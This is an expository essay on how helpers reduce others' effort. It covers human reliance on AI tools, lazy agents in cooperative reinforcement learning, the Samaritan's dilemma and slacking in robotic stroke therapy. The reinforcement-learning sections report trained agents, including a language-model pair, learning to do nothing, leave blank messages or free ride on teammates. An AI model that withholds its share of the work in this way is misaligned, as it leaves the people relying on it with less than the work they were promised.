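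*The Institutional Window* (2026) instead recommends countering fading skill by having people work a share of cases without decisive help. Its model assumes that people learn only from cases they work themselves and in which the AI would have failed. If each such case builds as much skill as an unworked case erodes, people must work 80% of cases to keep their skill when the AI is right 75% of the time, and 87% when it is right 85% of the time. In radiology, where the AI is much better, the estimated share is more than 90%. These shares depend heavily on the assumption about learning. In a variant where checking a correct answer builds as much skill as working on a failure, the required share is 50% however reliable the AI is.

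Workers may also spend the effort they save on further projects, as Qi and Wang (2026) assume in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a better AI always raises the number of projects that succeed if the worker judges the AI's ability correctly. The number can fall only if the worker overrates the AI by enough.

To see how large the damage can be, suppose that setting up a project takes an hour and that an hour of review rescues 63% of the projects the AI gets wrong. With 100 hours and no AI, a worker can complete at most 32 projects, by reviewing each for about 69 minutes. With an AI that succeeds 18% of the time, a worker who knows that rate completes 35. A worker who believes the same AI succeeds half the time sees no point in reviewing, so they start 100 projects and complete 18.

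Both workers put in 100 hours, so a helper that looked only at total effort could not tell them apart. Qi and Wang recommend correcting workers' beliefs about the AI, which nearly doubles output in the example without changing the AI. Mistaken beliefs are a less obvious explanation for the behavior of Dell'Acqua's recruiters, because they knew their algorithm's accuracy and had tried it on eight applications.

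### Evidence from chatbots and slogans

If a better helper often cancelled out its own advantage, people paired with strong and weak AI should perform about equally well. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports something close to this. In the data it analyses, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two chatbots. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o alone scored 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, but this 32-point gap shrank to about six points when people worked with them.

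The shrinkage could have happened without people trying less. People with the weak chatbot could still fall back on their own knowledge, and those with the strong one had less room to improve. People gained an estimated 16 points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o, so the better chatbot still helped more. They did better than they had alone even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. People with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone, so Collins's finding about the recruiters doesn't hold for every kind of task. However, both models date from 2024, and a current one would leave people far less to add on questions of this kind.

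The form of the help seems to matter more than its quality. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to 1,621 people who had received fixed recommendations with explanations and could not discuss them. These people gained only on questions the AI got right, and did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also received fixed recommendations. In a conversation, the partner has to contribute something before getting useful help, so conversational help may complement effort more, although the two sets of data also involved different tasks and AI systems.

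In all of these accounts, people ease off because the helper is good. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, found that people did less after seeing work they considered poor. They asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate the same three slogans encouraging the public to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI software had. At the end, everyone could suggest their own slogan. About 26% did, and the AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points.

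Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the effects as similar in the two countries, but the full paper attributes the fall in effort mainly to the Dutch respondents. Nikolova and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Abel and Johnson that found the opposite result. People who believed ChatGPT had written a short story then transcribed about 19% more words than people who believed a human had. Copying text and inventing a slogan are different kinds of effort, and people did not work with an AI in either study.

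The respondents who saw the AI label rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive, and had less trust in the software's ability to write good ones. If they had been considering whether their own slogan was still needed, this should have made them more willing to offer one. They also found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, which fits the idea that people contribute less when they feel a machine has already done the part worth doing. Making the software worse probably wouldn't get such people to contribute again, since they already had a low opinion of it.

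## Lazy agents in cooperative reinforcement learning

People who worked after a robot or with an algorithm could save at least a little attention by easing off. Software agents that learn to work as a team can also stop contributing, and researchers call an agent that settles into contributing little or nothing a lazy agent. In most of the tasks researchers give these agents, standing still saves them nothing, so the explanation has to come from how they learn.

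### Learning from one shared score

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Many methods do this by estimating the value of each action, which Kapoor (2018) defines in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and behaves as usual afterwards. Early estimates are poor, so the agent also has to explore, which means taking actions it does not yet rate highly to find out where they lead.

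Agents in a cooperative team usually share a single reward. When two robots out of four deliver a box, all four receive the same points, including one that stayed in a corner the whole time. Working out how much each agent's actions contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways a team reward can mislead agents. In the first, an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of sight, and learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time. In the second, called the lazy agent problem, one agent has learned to do something useful, and a teammate that is still exploring gets in its way and lowers the team's reward. The teammate then learns that the reward is higher when it does nothing.

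They illustrate this with a football team of two players whose only reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots turn out worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. It also loses the practice that might have made it a good scorer.

### Why accurate credit can teach idleness

Suppose an able agent earns 0.9 points per round while its partner stays idle. When the partner explores, it earns 0.1 but gets in the way, so the able agent earns only 0.7. If both were fully trained, they would earn 1.6 together. The last column of the table gives the difference reward, which is the team's score minus what it would have scored if the partner had stayed idle.

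| Partner's behaviour | Able agent earns | Partner earns | Team score | Partner's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Explores without getting in the way | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Explores and gets in the way | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Fully trained | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.7 |

The difference reward handles noise well. If luck makes the team score vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.5, a partner that sees only the team score would need about 200 rounds of exploring and 200 of idling to detect a gap of 0.1 at twice its standard error. If a simulator can replay each round with the same luck and the partner idle, the luck cancels out and one round is enough. In the second row of the table, this lets the partner discover that its small contribution is worth making.

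In the third row, the difference reward is correctly −0.1, because the partner reduces the team's reward by 0.2 and adds only 0.1. Removing the noise therefore teaches the partner to stay idle sooner. Better credit assignment clears up confusion about who did what, but the partner's interference here is real.

The partner would have to lower the team's score for a while before it could raise it. If it needs 1,000 rounds of practice, the team loses 100 points, then earns them back in the first 143 rounds after training, at 0.7 points per round. A learner that compares only the scores of the actions it has tried so far cannot discover this later gain. Difference rewards also have the practical drawback, mentioned by Sunehag and colleagues, that computing them requires knowledge of the whole system's state.

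### Dividing the team's value among its agents

Their own method, the value-decomposition network, also tries to work out each agent's share. For two agents, it approximates the value of a joint action as

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂),

where h is what an agent has observed so far and a is the action it takes. Training compares only the sum with the team reward, so neither agent receives a reward of its own, and the network has to find a split that fits the record. Afterwards each agent simply picks the action with the highest value in its own term. This also maximises the sum, so the agents can act without consulting each other.

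The researchers tested this on three kinds of grid-world task for two agents, each of which saw only a small area around itself. In Switch, the agents started at opposite ends of a map with narrow corridors and had to change places, so one sometimes had to back out to let the other pass. In Fetch, they earned 3 points for picking up an object on the far side of the map and another 5 for bringing it home. They did best by taking turns, with one reaching the pick-up point as the other got home. In Checkers, one agent scored 10 for the team for every apple it ate and lost 10 for every lemon, while the other gained or lost only 1. A wall of lemons stood in front of the apples, so the weaker scorer had to eat the lemons and leave the apples to its teammate.

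Sunehag and colleagues compared value decomposition with two other methods. In one, two separate learners each received the team reward. In the other, a single network chose both agents' moves, which often left one agent active and the other lazy. Value decomposition did much better than either, with or without additions such as communication between the agents.

However, value decomposition still produced a lazy agent on the version of Fetch with only one corridor, unless the two agents shared the same network weights. A wandering agent can also block a working one most when there is only one corridor. The worked example suggests why splitting the value is not enough there. If the sum has to equal 0.9 when the partner idles and 0.8 when it explores, the partner's own term must be 0.1 lower for exploring, just like the difference reward.

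Sharing weights helps because the idle agent immediately gains whatever the active agent learns. It can skip most of the clumsy stage and go almost straight to the last row of the table. But weight sharing suits agents with similar jobs, and it caused difficulties in Checkers, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's. It also doesn't work when the helper's partner is a person, since the helper can't copy its skill to them.

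Rewarding each agent for its own points is not a remedy in Checkers, because the weaker agent's job is to eat lemons, and it loses points for each one.

### Rewarding involvement and activity

Later researchers tried to discourage idleness directly. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) gave each agent the team reward if it had helped cause that reward, and zero otherwise. They wrote a rule for each task to decide which agents had helped. When a team of four caught prey, for example, an agent got credit only if it had prey in view just before the capture. They tested the method on catching prey, felling trees and two battles in the video game StarCraft, and compared it with separate learners that always received the full team reward.

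Agents with the causal factor learned all four tasks and eventually matched QMIX, a well-known method that trains the team centrally, although they took longer to learn to fell trees. The separate learners did slightly worse at catching prey and in the smaller battle, had widely varying results in the larger one, and failed at felling trees. In a version of the five-agent battle with rarer rewards, only two of the five separate learners ever shot at the enemy, while the others roamed. All five shot when the factor determined their credit. The same researchers report a similar result for four simulated warehouse robots in *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023). Each box took two robots to carry, and in the episode they examined, one of the separate learners carried almost none. With the causal factor, the four robots carried about the same number each.

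These rules test whether an agent was nearby more than whether it caused anything. An agent that watches a capture from the next square gets full credit, while one that drives the prey towards its teammates and then loses sight of it gets none. Pina and colleagues also trained a network to infer the factor from recorded episodes, and it agreed with the rules 67% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. In most of the disagreements, the network gave credit and the rules did not. Such a mistake does little damage because it only returns the agent to the ordinary team reward. But the comparison measures how well the network reproduced the rules, and the rules themselves may be wrong.

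In the worked example, the causal factor encourages the partner to act by distorting its reward. An idle partner now receives 0 instead of 0.9, while an exploring partner that meets the rule receives the full 0.8. Exploring therefore looks better than idling by 0.8, although it lowers the team's reward by 0.1. This distortion keeps the partner exploring while it is still clumsy, but it would also encourage an agent that halved the team's score and never improved. Team scores rose in these tasks, so the distortion did more good than harm.

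*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) gives agents a bonus for affecting their environment. The paper divides the state of the world into an internal part, belonging to the agents, and an external part, and defines an agent as fully lazy if its action makes no difference to the external part. A learned model predicts what would have happened under each of the other actions the agent could have taken. The agent's bonus for diligence increases with the distance between the actual outcome and the average of these predictions. A second bonus applies the same idea to the team's joint action. The method achieved the best results to date on versions of StarCraft and a football simulator in which rewards were rare.

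In the example, the bonus for exploring would have to exceed 0.1 to get the partner to move. But the bonus rewards any kind of change, so it would also reward a football player for kicking the ball towards their own goal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that laziness may involve more than failing to affect the external state, and that their method requires a task where the internal and external parts can be separated.

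*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) takes another approach, aimed at teammates whose behaviour keeps changing during training. A language model ranks situations for each agent on the assumption that the agent's teammate will do what is best for the team, and these rankings become the agent's individual reward. This keeps the agent from learning to make up for a lazy teammate or wait for an indecisive one. The assumption could hurt the team's performance if the real teammate never becomes any good.

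### Pairs and teams of language models

Lazy agents also appear when language models work together. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair in which one agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carried out the steps, with a single reward for the final answer. They measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and checking how much the prediction of the next message changed. During training, the second agent's influence fell towards zero, and it left its messages blank or repeated the planner's. The trained pair, built on a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 52.0% over seven benchmarks, while a single agent trained on its own averaged 55.1%.

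Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. All else being equal, each turn of a correct two-turn solution is reinforced twice as strongly as each turn of a four-turn one, and a pair finishes sooner when one agent says little. They add that short failures are also penalised less, but this seems to be a mistake, since the same division makes the penalty per turn larger. The bias therefore only partly explains the laziness. The researchers removed the division, rewarded messages that influenced later steps, and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The average rose to 58.4%. Restoring the division lowered the score on a set of Olympiad problems from 52.3% to 47.9%, and removing the reward for influence lowered it from 52.3% to 45.3%.

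A shared reward does not always produce lazy agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent and up to eight specialists with one shared reward, without trying to work out which agents had earned it. The average score on 16 benchmarks the agents had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. An offer of help does not show that the work was done, but these teams did not end up with only one active agent.

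Shared weights probably don't explain the difference, because all of these agents had them and so did the pair that went quiet. The deadline is a more likely reason. The specialists worked in parallel under a time limit, so less work was finished in time if one of them was idle. The mathematics pair took turns, and the training formula favoured finishing in fewer turns. Zarov and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their recipe differed in many other ways.

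Participation can still fall when several users each have their own agent. *Worse Together* (2026) found that separate agents often did worse than a single coordinator serving everyone, and listed declining participation as one of several causes.

### When effort has a price

Most of these agents lose nothing by acting, but *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do. Two simulated cooks shared a reward of 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each lost 0.2 points for every move of its own and 2 for a collision. In all 30 training runs with a standard method, one cook learned to avoid moving and rely on the other's work. When the researchers paired cooks from different runs, some pairs consisted of two idle cooks and performed badly.

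Their remedy is to train each agent against plausible failures of its teammate, using a stand-in that acts to lower the agent's score but must stay close to the real teammate's behaviour. Suppose both agents receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. An agent that works always gets 0.6, while an agent that idles gets p on average, where p is the probability that its teammate works. Idling is therefore better beside a reliable teammate, until p falls below 0.6. An agent that is already free riding has the most to lose if its teammate stops, so practising against that possibility changes its behaviour most.

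With enough of this caution, free riding disappeared from the kitchen task and the cooks earned more. In a chasing game, the cautious agents did slightly worse with the teammates they had trained with but much better with new ones.

Qu and colleagues also paired language models of unequal size to debate mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models finally got right rose by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, which paired a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one, it rose from 71.0% to 84.8%. The task did not penalize effort, so the gains are better evidence that models resisted their partners' errors than that they free rode less.

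The cooks fairly closely resemble human free riders, and the partner in the earlier model whose best effort falls as the helper improves. They idle because it saves them something and the other cook will do the work. *Avalon-M1* includes a similar case. At intervals during training, Zarov and colleagues had the language-model agents play a game in which each could keep its tokens or contribute them to a common pool. Without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31% and recovered only to about half. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

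Unlike human loafers, the agents in the football example have no effort to save. In both cases a capable teammate has made their contribution dispensable, but the agents are more like a new kitchen hand who stands against the wall because every attempt to help slows the chef down. Individual microphones kept the shouting students at full effort, but an equally precise measurement would teach an agent that interferes with its teammate to keep out of the way.

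When the helper leaves, a loafing worker who notices can usually take over the job, but a lazy agent may never have learned how to do it. Pina and colleagues point out that such an agent would not be fit to join a new team.

### Training a helper beside a learner

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a helper beside a partner who is still learning and compares different ways of helping. Developers often avoid this situation. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model that directs a group of subagents, trained only the directing agent and froze the rest, because credit for results was ambiguous and joint training was unstable. Developers can't freeze a partner who is a pupil or a trainee.

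In the worked example, if the able agent carries on as usual, the team loses 0.1 in each round that the partner practises, but the partner's reward discourages practising, so something else has to make it continue. A bonus for activity could do this, but it might also reward useless activity.

The able agent could instead stand aside for some rounds. The team then earns 0 if the partner idles and 0.1 if it explores, so the ordinary team reward favours trying, and nobody has to judge the partner's effort. But the team loses 0.8 points in each such round, eight times as much. If the partner needs 1,000 rounds of practice, the team loses 800 points and would need about 1,143 rounds of working together to earn them back. This also assumes that what the partner learns alone carries over to working as a pair, which is doubtful in a narrow corridor.

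The team would give up the least reward if the able agent kept working but made room for its partner. When the partner explores, the able agent loses 0.2 and the partner brings in 0.1. If the able agent could avoid more than half of its loss, perhaps by keeping to one side or letting the partner go first, exploring would raise the team's score and the partner would learn from the team reward alone. The remedies above all change the rewards or practice conditions of whichever agent might be lazy, and none makes the able agent adjust in this way.

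Adding agents one at a time may also help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), simulated robots learned to dig in a shared space, and the researchers trained the larger teams by adding one robot at a time. This produced the highest rewards for teams of four and five. It also made the workload more unequal, because the robots learned that digging all at once clogged the site.

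Some of the idle robots were therefore doing what was best for the team. The same would be true of the partner in the example if a fully trained pair earned only 0.85. A helper that gave less assistance whenever a teammate stopped moving would push those robots back into the queue.

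## A helper who cannot credibly refuse: the Samaritan's dilemma

If an able partner stops trying because help always comes, the helper could threaten to stop helping. But a helper who cares about its partner would usually rather help than refuse, and a partner who knows this can ignore the threat. Economists call this problem the Samaritan's dilemma.

### Buchanan's two versions

The economist James Buchanan named the dilemma in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. He described a game in which a Samaritan decides whether to give and a recipient decides whether to work.

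In the active version of the dilemma, the helper most prefers to help a partner who works, but would rather help an idle partner than refuse anyone. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's payoffs, which rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The helper gets 4 or 3 by helping and 2 or 1 by refusing, so it helps whatever the partner does. A partner who is sure of help gets 3 by working and 4 by idling, so the partner idles and the helper gets 3 instead of 4.

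In the passive version, the helper would rather not help a partner who is working, but will help one who does nothing. The partner works if it expects a refusal and idles if it expects help, so working without help and idling with help are both stable outcomes. Sescon compares the helper's position to facing a ransom demand, because a helper who refuses has to live with what happens to the partner.

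*Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) distinguishes the two helpers by what they care about. The passive helper may care only about what it gives and how well off the partner is. The active helper also has its own stake in the partner's work, and wants the partner to work even when the partner would be happier not working.

Buchanan believed the dilemma had become common in wealthy societies. According to an account of his essay in ProMarket, an economics publication, he thought people had grown too "soft" to bear the short-term pain of refusing. A column in the Concord Monitor points out that he jumps from a two-person game to a whole society of Samaritans and "parasites". A game can show what follows from certain preferences, but not how common those preferences are.

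### A game with numbers

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the helper's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner works | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| Helper helps | 4, 3 | 0.5, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the partner works, the helper gets 4 by helping and 3 by refusing. If the partner idles, the helper gets 0.5 by helping and 0 by refusing. The helper does better by helping in both cases, so the partner can count on help. With help, the partner gets 3 for working and 4 for idling, so it idles, and the helper gets 0.5. If the partner expected a refusal, it would work, because it would get 1 for working and 0 for idling.

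If the helper can make a binding promise to help only if the partner works, the partner gets 3 by working and 0 by not working. It therefore works, and the helper gets 4. The promise gains the helper 3.5 but loses the partner 1. A partner who cannot work loses much more, falling from 4 to 0, while the helper loses only 0.5 by refusing. A helper that considered only its own payoffs would favour this rule even if 85% of its partners were unable to work.

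Without the promise, the outcome is lopsided but not wasteful in the economist's usual sense, because any other cell in the table that is better for one side is worse for the other. Marciano (2014), in *Exploitation, Mutual Advantage and The Myth of the Samaritan's Dilemma*, goes further and argues that Samaritans gain from their altruism and have an interest in encouraging parasites. *Altruism, predation and the Samaritan's dilemma* similarly finds that "exploited" Samaritans can be happier than players in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two selfish people fail to cooperate.

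If the helper can share its gain, it can get the partner to work without refusing anyone. Suppose it keeps helping everyone and pays a bonus of 2 for working. An able partner then gets 5 by working and 4 by idling, and the helper ends up with 2 instead of 0.5. A partner who cannot work still gets 4. The helper gets less than it would with a binding threat, and the partner has to trust it to pay the bonus afterwards.

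Here the helper gets 3 from refusing a partner who then works and 0.5 from helping an idle one, so even a permanent refusal would be better for the helper than giving in. In Buchanan's active version, the order is reversed, with 2 for refusing a working partner and 3 for helping an idle one. Refusal then makes sense only as a temporary way to get the partner working, after which the helper can help again.

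### Refusing once to be believed later

Buchanan called the willingness to accept this temporary loss strategic courage. In the table, the helper loses 0.5 by refusing an idle partner once. If this convinces the partner that help depends on work, the helper gains 3.5 in every later round. Even if only one round follows, refusing is worthwhile if it has more than a one in seven chance of convincing the partner. Holding out is harder for the partner, which loses 3 in each round it idles without help and gains only 1 in each later round if the helper gives in.

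The helper therefore seems to be in the stronger position, but only if the partner believes the helper would refuse if the partner idled. Suppose the partner puts the probability of refusal at r. Idling is then worth 4(1 − r) on average, while working is worth 3, so the partner works only if r is more than one quarter.

Whether one refusal gets an idle partner to work depends on how likely the partner already thought it was that the helper was strict. Suppose a strict helper always refuses an idle partner, while a kind one bluffs by refusing a tenth of the time. A partner who thinks there is a 5% chance that the helper is strict expects a refusal with probability 14.5%, and idles. A single refusal raises the chance that the helper is strict to 34% and the chance of another refusal to 41%, so the partner starts working. If the partner had put the chance of strictness at only 1%, the first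 refusal would raise it to 9% and the chance of another refusal to 18%, and the partner would keep idling until a second refusal.

If the partner is certain that the helper is kind, and both know when the game will end, refusing achieves nothing. In the last round, refusing can't bring the helper any future gain, so it helps, and the partner makes no effort. A refusal in the second-to-last round can't change this, so the helper has no reason to refuse then either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A helper can build a reputation for strictness only if the partner is unsure whether the helper is kind or when the game will end.

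Kindness also makes refusing harder. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* concludes that the more altruistic Samaritans are, the less likely they are to show strategic courage. If the helper in the table adds the partner's payoff to its own, refusing an idle partner lowers its payoff by 4.5 instead of 0.5. The later gain shrinks from 3.5 to 2.5 per round because the helper also minds that the partner is worse off. If the partner might starve, no later gain may be large enough to justify refusing.

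A kind helper will also want to exempt partners who cannot work, which gives able partners a reason to hide what they can do. An able partner who successfully pretends to be unable gets 4, while one who admits being able has to work and gets 3. Repeated refusals do not reliably reveal who is pretending, because a stubborn able partner might stay idle through all of them, just as a partner who cannot work will. The partner who cannot work also loses 4 with each refusal.

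### Deciding in advance how much to give

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, analyse two parties who care about each other's welfare, such as two individuals or a social bureau and its client. They show that one may free ride on the other's concern, leaving both worse off than they could be.

Suppose a brother has $90,000 to live on for two years, and his sister will have $90,000 in the second year. She will then add to his savings until he has half as much to spend as she has left. He likes to spread his spending evenly, so he ranks plans by multiplying the two years' spending, in thousands of dollars. If he spends everything in the first year, she gives him $30,000, and the plan scores 90 × 30 = 2,700. If he saves $30,000, she gives him only $10,000, and the plan scores 60 × 40 = 2,400. He therefore saves nothing.

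If she instead promised him $30,000 however much he saved, he would save $30,000 and score 60 × 60 = 3,600. Both would benefit, because she would give no more than before and see him better off. But once he had saved, she would be tempted to give him only $10,000, so she would have to keep a promise not to cut her help because he had saved. Any helper that does less as its partner does better can create the same problem if the partner values the help itself.

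Dijkstra shows that a helper can get its best outcome by moving first with a fixed offer, like the sister's, if small changes in the partner's effort affect only the partner's own payoff. The game in the table doesn't meet this condition, because the partner's work also benefits the helper, and a fixed promise of help would leave the partner idle. A helper therefore has good reason to make its help depend on effort only if someone besides the partner is affected by that effort, or if the partner misjudges its own interests.

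Dijkstra compares this with the economist Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem, which implies that the giver should move last. Suppose a mother has $100 and her son has $20, and she always brings him up to a third of the family's income. She would give him $20, leaving him with $40. Now suppose he can do something that costs him $10 and earns her $40. If she decides on her gift afterwards, the family has $150 and he ends up with $50, so even a selfish son will do it. If she gives him the $20 first, he would lose $10 by doing it.

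This works because only money is at stake. When the partner has to give up leisure to work, as in Dijkstra's version of the Samaritan's dilemma, a helper who moves last gives the partner a reason to work less and appear needier.

### Making the refusal stick

According to Sescon, Buchanan recommended setting rules in advance and leaving decisions to an agent told to follow them. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, describe his proposals as an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that avoid personal involvement. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* argues that private organisations can reduce the dilemma by adopting binding rules, using the example of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s. A single association can show that such rules are workable, but it is weak evidence that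 they made recipients work more.

Incentive trusts apply the same idea within families. A parent can leave money on the condition that a child finishes a degree, or have the trust pay a dollar for every dollar the child earns. The child can't negotiate the terms, but the terms also make no allowance for an illness the parent did not foresee.

Software can also serve as Buchanan's agent. A tutoring program that withholds answers feels no distress when a student pleads, and its developer does not have to watch. But the refusal has little effect if the student can get the answer from another chatbot, and a developer who loses users this way may stop withholding answers.

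Changing the kind of help can remove the need to refuse. *Transmuting Samaritan's Dilemmas in Irrigation Aid* (2010) considers aid that may discourage farmers from maintaining their own irrigation systems. It suggests changing the payoffs so that both sides do better by investing together.

Sescon makes a similar point with an invented farming household that works four hours. If a donor gives the household just the food it lacks, it still works four hours, but if the donor gives more, it works two. If the donor gives a tractor and training, the household works eight hours, as long as it has enough land to use them. Without enough land, it may rent out the tractor and work less. In Sescon's analysis, the dilemma arises only when help substitutes for the recipient's effort.

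### Whether people work less when help arrives

Sescon also looked for the dilemma in Philippine household data. Overall, people who received more in gifts and remittances worked less, as the dilemma predicts, but among people who already worked a lot, those who received more worked more. The overall result is hard to interpret because relatives may send more money to people who are short of work, which would produce the same pattern even if the money led nobody to work less.

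An experiment can avoid this problem by deciding who faces transfers. In *Do informal transfers induce lower efforts?*, Alger, Juarez and colleagues (2018) gave people in rural Mexico a task that took real effort and compared how hard they worked with and without transfers between participants. Transfers might weaken the incentive to work, since people who earn more have to share and people who earn less receive something anyway. But people who care about those they share with might work harder. Participants did not work less when there were transfers. This is evidence against the assumption that people ease off whenever they can expect support, although a short experiment can't show what years of dependable support would do.

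Other research looks at whether helpers can bring themselves to refuse. *Empathic Responsiveness* reports an experiment in which people learned about a welfare recipient's attitude to work and then decided how much money to offer. Among donors with strong humanitarian and egalitarian values, the median offer was $5 to a recipient who seemed industrious and $1 to one who seemed lazy.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the kindest helpers are the least able to refuse. But the donors were deciding about a stranger, and refusing a stranger is probably easier than refusing someone who will be back tomorrow. The experiment also does not show whether a smaller gift would have made anyone work more.

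### Moral objections to conditional help

Buchanan assumed that charity is meant to change the recipient's behaviour and has no value in itself. According to ProMarket, the dilemma disappears if a Samaritan gets enough satisfaction from relieving someone's need, because the Samaritan is then content to help a person who makes no effort. The relationship is still unequal, and Buchanan objected to that. His ethic of responsibility requires people to help only those willing to make an effort, even when refusing the others is painful.

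In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued instead that people have a duty to reduce suffering when they can do so without significant loss to themselves or others. He compared failing in this duty to letting a child drown in a shallow pond. Few people would ask whether the child had been careless before pulling it out, and on this view an idle person's need also counts, whatever caused it.

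Someone who accepts Singer's argument could still support refusing help if that reduced suffering in the long run. Their disagreement with Buchanan would then be mostly about whether refusing works, and the evidence gives little reason to be confident that it does. Others believe that people in serious need have a claim to help that does not depend on its later effects. They would object to letting an idle person starve even if this reliably made others work.

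A partial refusal avoids some of this conflict. In the table, the helper could promise full help to a partner who works and help worth 2 to one who does not. An able partner would still prefer working, which is worth 3, to idling, which is worth 2. A partner who cannot work would fall from 4 to 2 instead of to 0. Buchanan's logic requires only that idling be worth less than working, so it doesn't justify leaving anyone with nothing.

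Conditional help can also be criticised as paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. The able partner in the table is worse off by its own standards when help is conditional, so the helper can't defend the rule as good for the partner unless the payoffs leave something out, such as a skill the partner would gain by practising. The helper can avoid this criticism by justifying the rule by the burden on itself or by other people's needs, as when a nurse lets a patient dress himself so that she can see someone else.

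The charge is weaker still when the partner has asked for the condition. A student might tell a tutor not to give her any answers until she has tried the exercise, and then beg for one the night before a deadline. Whatever the tutor does, he goes against one of her wishes, but if he refuses, he is at least keeping to a rule she chose.

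## Stroke patients in a robotic arm that does only what is needed

A stroke often leaves one arm weak, and patients try to regain its use by practising movements they can't yet complete alone. Therapists support the arm while the patient tries, and since about 1990 engineers have built robots that do the same. A robot can do this for hours, but it can also do the work the patient came to practise. Withholding help is rarely an option because many patients could barely practise without it, so engineers have designed robots that reduce their help whenever the movement goes well.

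When a patient eases off, rehabilitation researchers call it "slacking." Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. Unlike free riding, it requires no decision to leave the work to someone else. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) describes a study in which people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when a stiff robot moved their legs on a treadmill than when therapists helped them by hand.

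### A robot that learns how much to lift

In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) tested a robot of this kind with 11 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. Each sat with the weaker arm in Pneu-WREX, a compressed-air exoskeleton that supported its own weight. A target moved slowly across a screen, and the patient followed it by moving a hand.

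The robot pulled the hand towards the target with a soft, spring-like force. This was too weak to lift a relaxed arm, which took about 40 newtons, and on its own would have left such an arm hanging 37 cm too low. The robot therefore also built up a map of how much extra force the arm needed in different places, using 120 points spaced 10 cm apart. When the hand strayed from the target, the robot adjusted the force at the nearest points. It needed only the hand's position and speed to do this, not the patient's diagnosis or muscle activity.

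The researchers compared two versions of the robot. One kept all the force it had learned to apply. In the other, the learned force decayed by about 10% a second, so the robot kept supporting the arm only if errors kept occurring. The researchers chose this rate by asking pilot participants to stay passive and finding the fastest decay at which the robot could still bring their arms into a target 2.5 cm wide.

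All 11 patients could reach seven widely spaced targets with the robot's help. For the main comparison, they followed a target back and forth 20 times between two points 30 cm apart. Without decay, the robot ended up carrying nearly the whole weight of the arm, whether the patient was mildly or severely impaired. This happened even when patients were supposed to move actively from the start, so telling them to take part did not prevent slacking.

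With decay, the robot gave less support to patients who were less impaired. Support fell roughly in a straight line as scores rose on the Fugl-Meyer scale, which runs from 0 for total impairment of the arm to 66 for none, so patients who could lift more of their arm's weight did so. Tracking errors were larger than without decay but stayed under 2 cm.

### Why the robot takes over

A one-dimensional version shows why the decay matters. Let the weight of the arm be 1. The robot has learned to supply a force a and the patient a force h, so x = 1 − a − h is the part of the weight that neither supports. The larger x is, the further the arm hangs below the target. After each movement, both sides add force in proportion to this error and lose a fraction of the force they had:

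a′ = (1 − φ)a + gx

h′ = (1 − ψ)h + kx

Here g and k measure how strongly the robot and the patient respond to an error, and φ and ψ are the rates at which their forces decay. The ψ term represents slacking, because the patient's force shrinks by a fraction ψ each time even if the error is zero.

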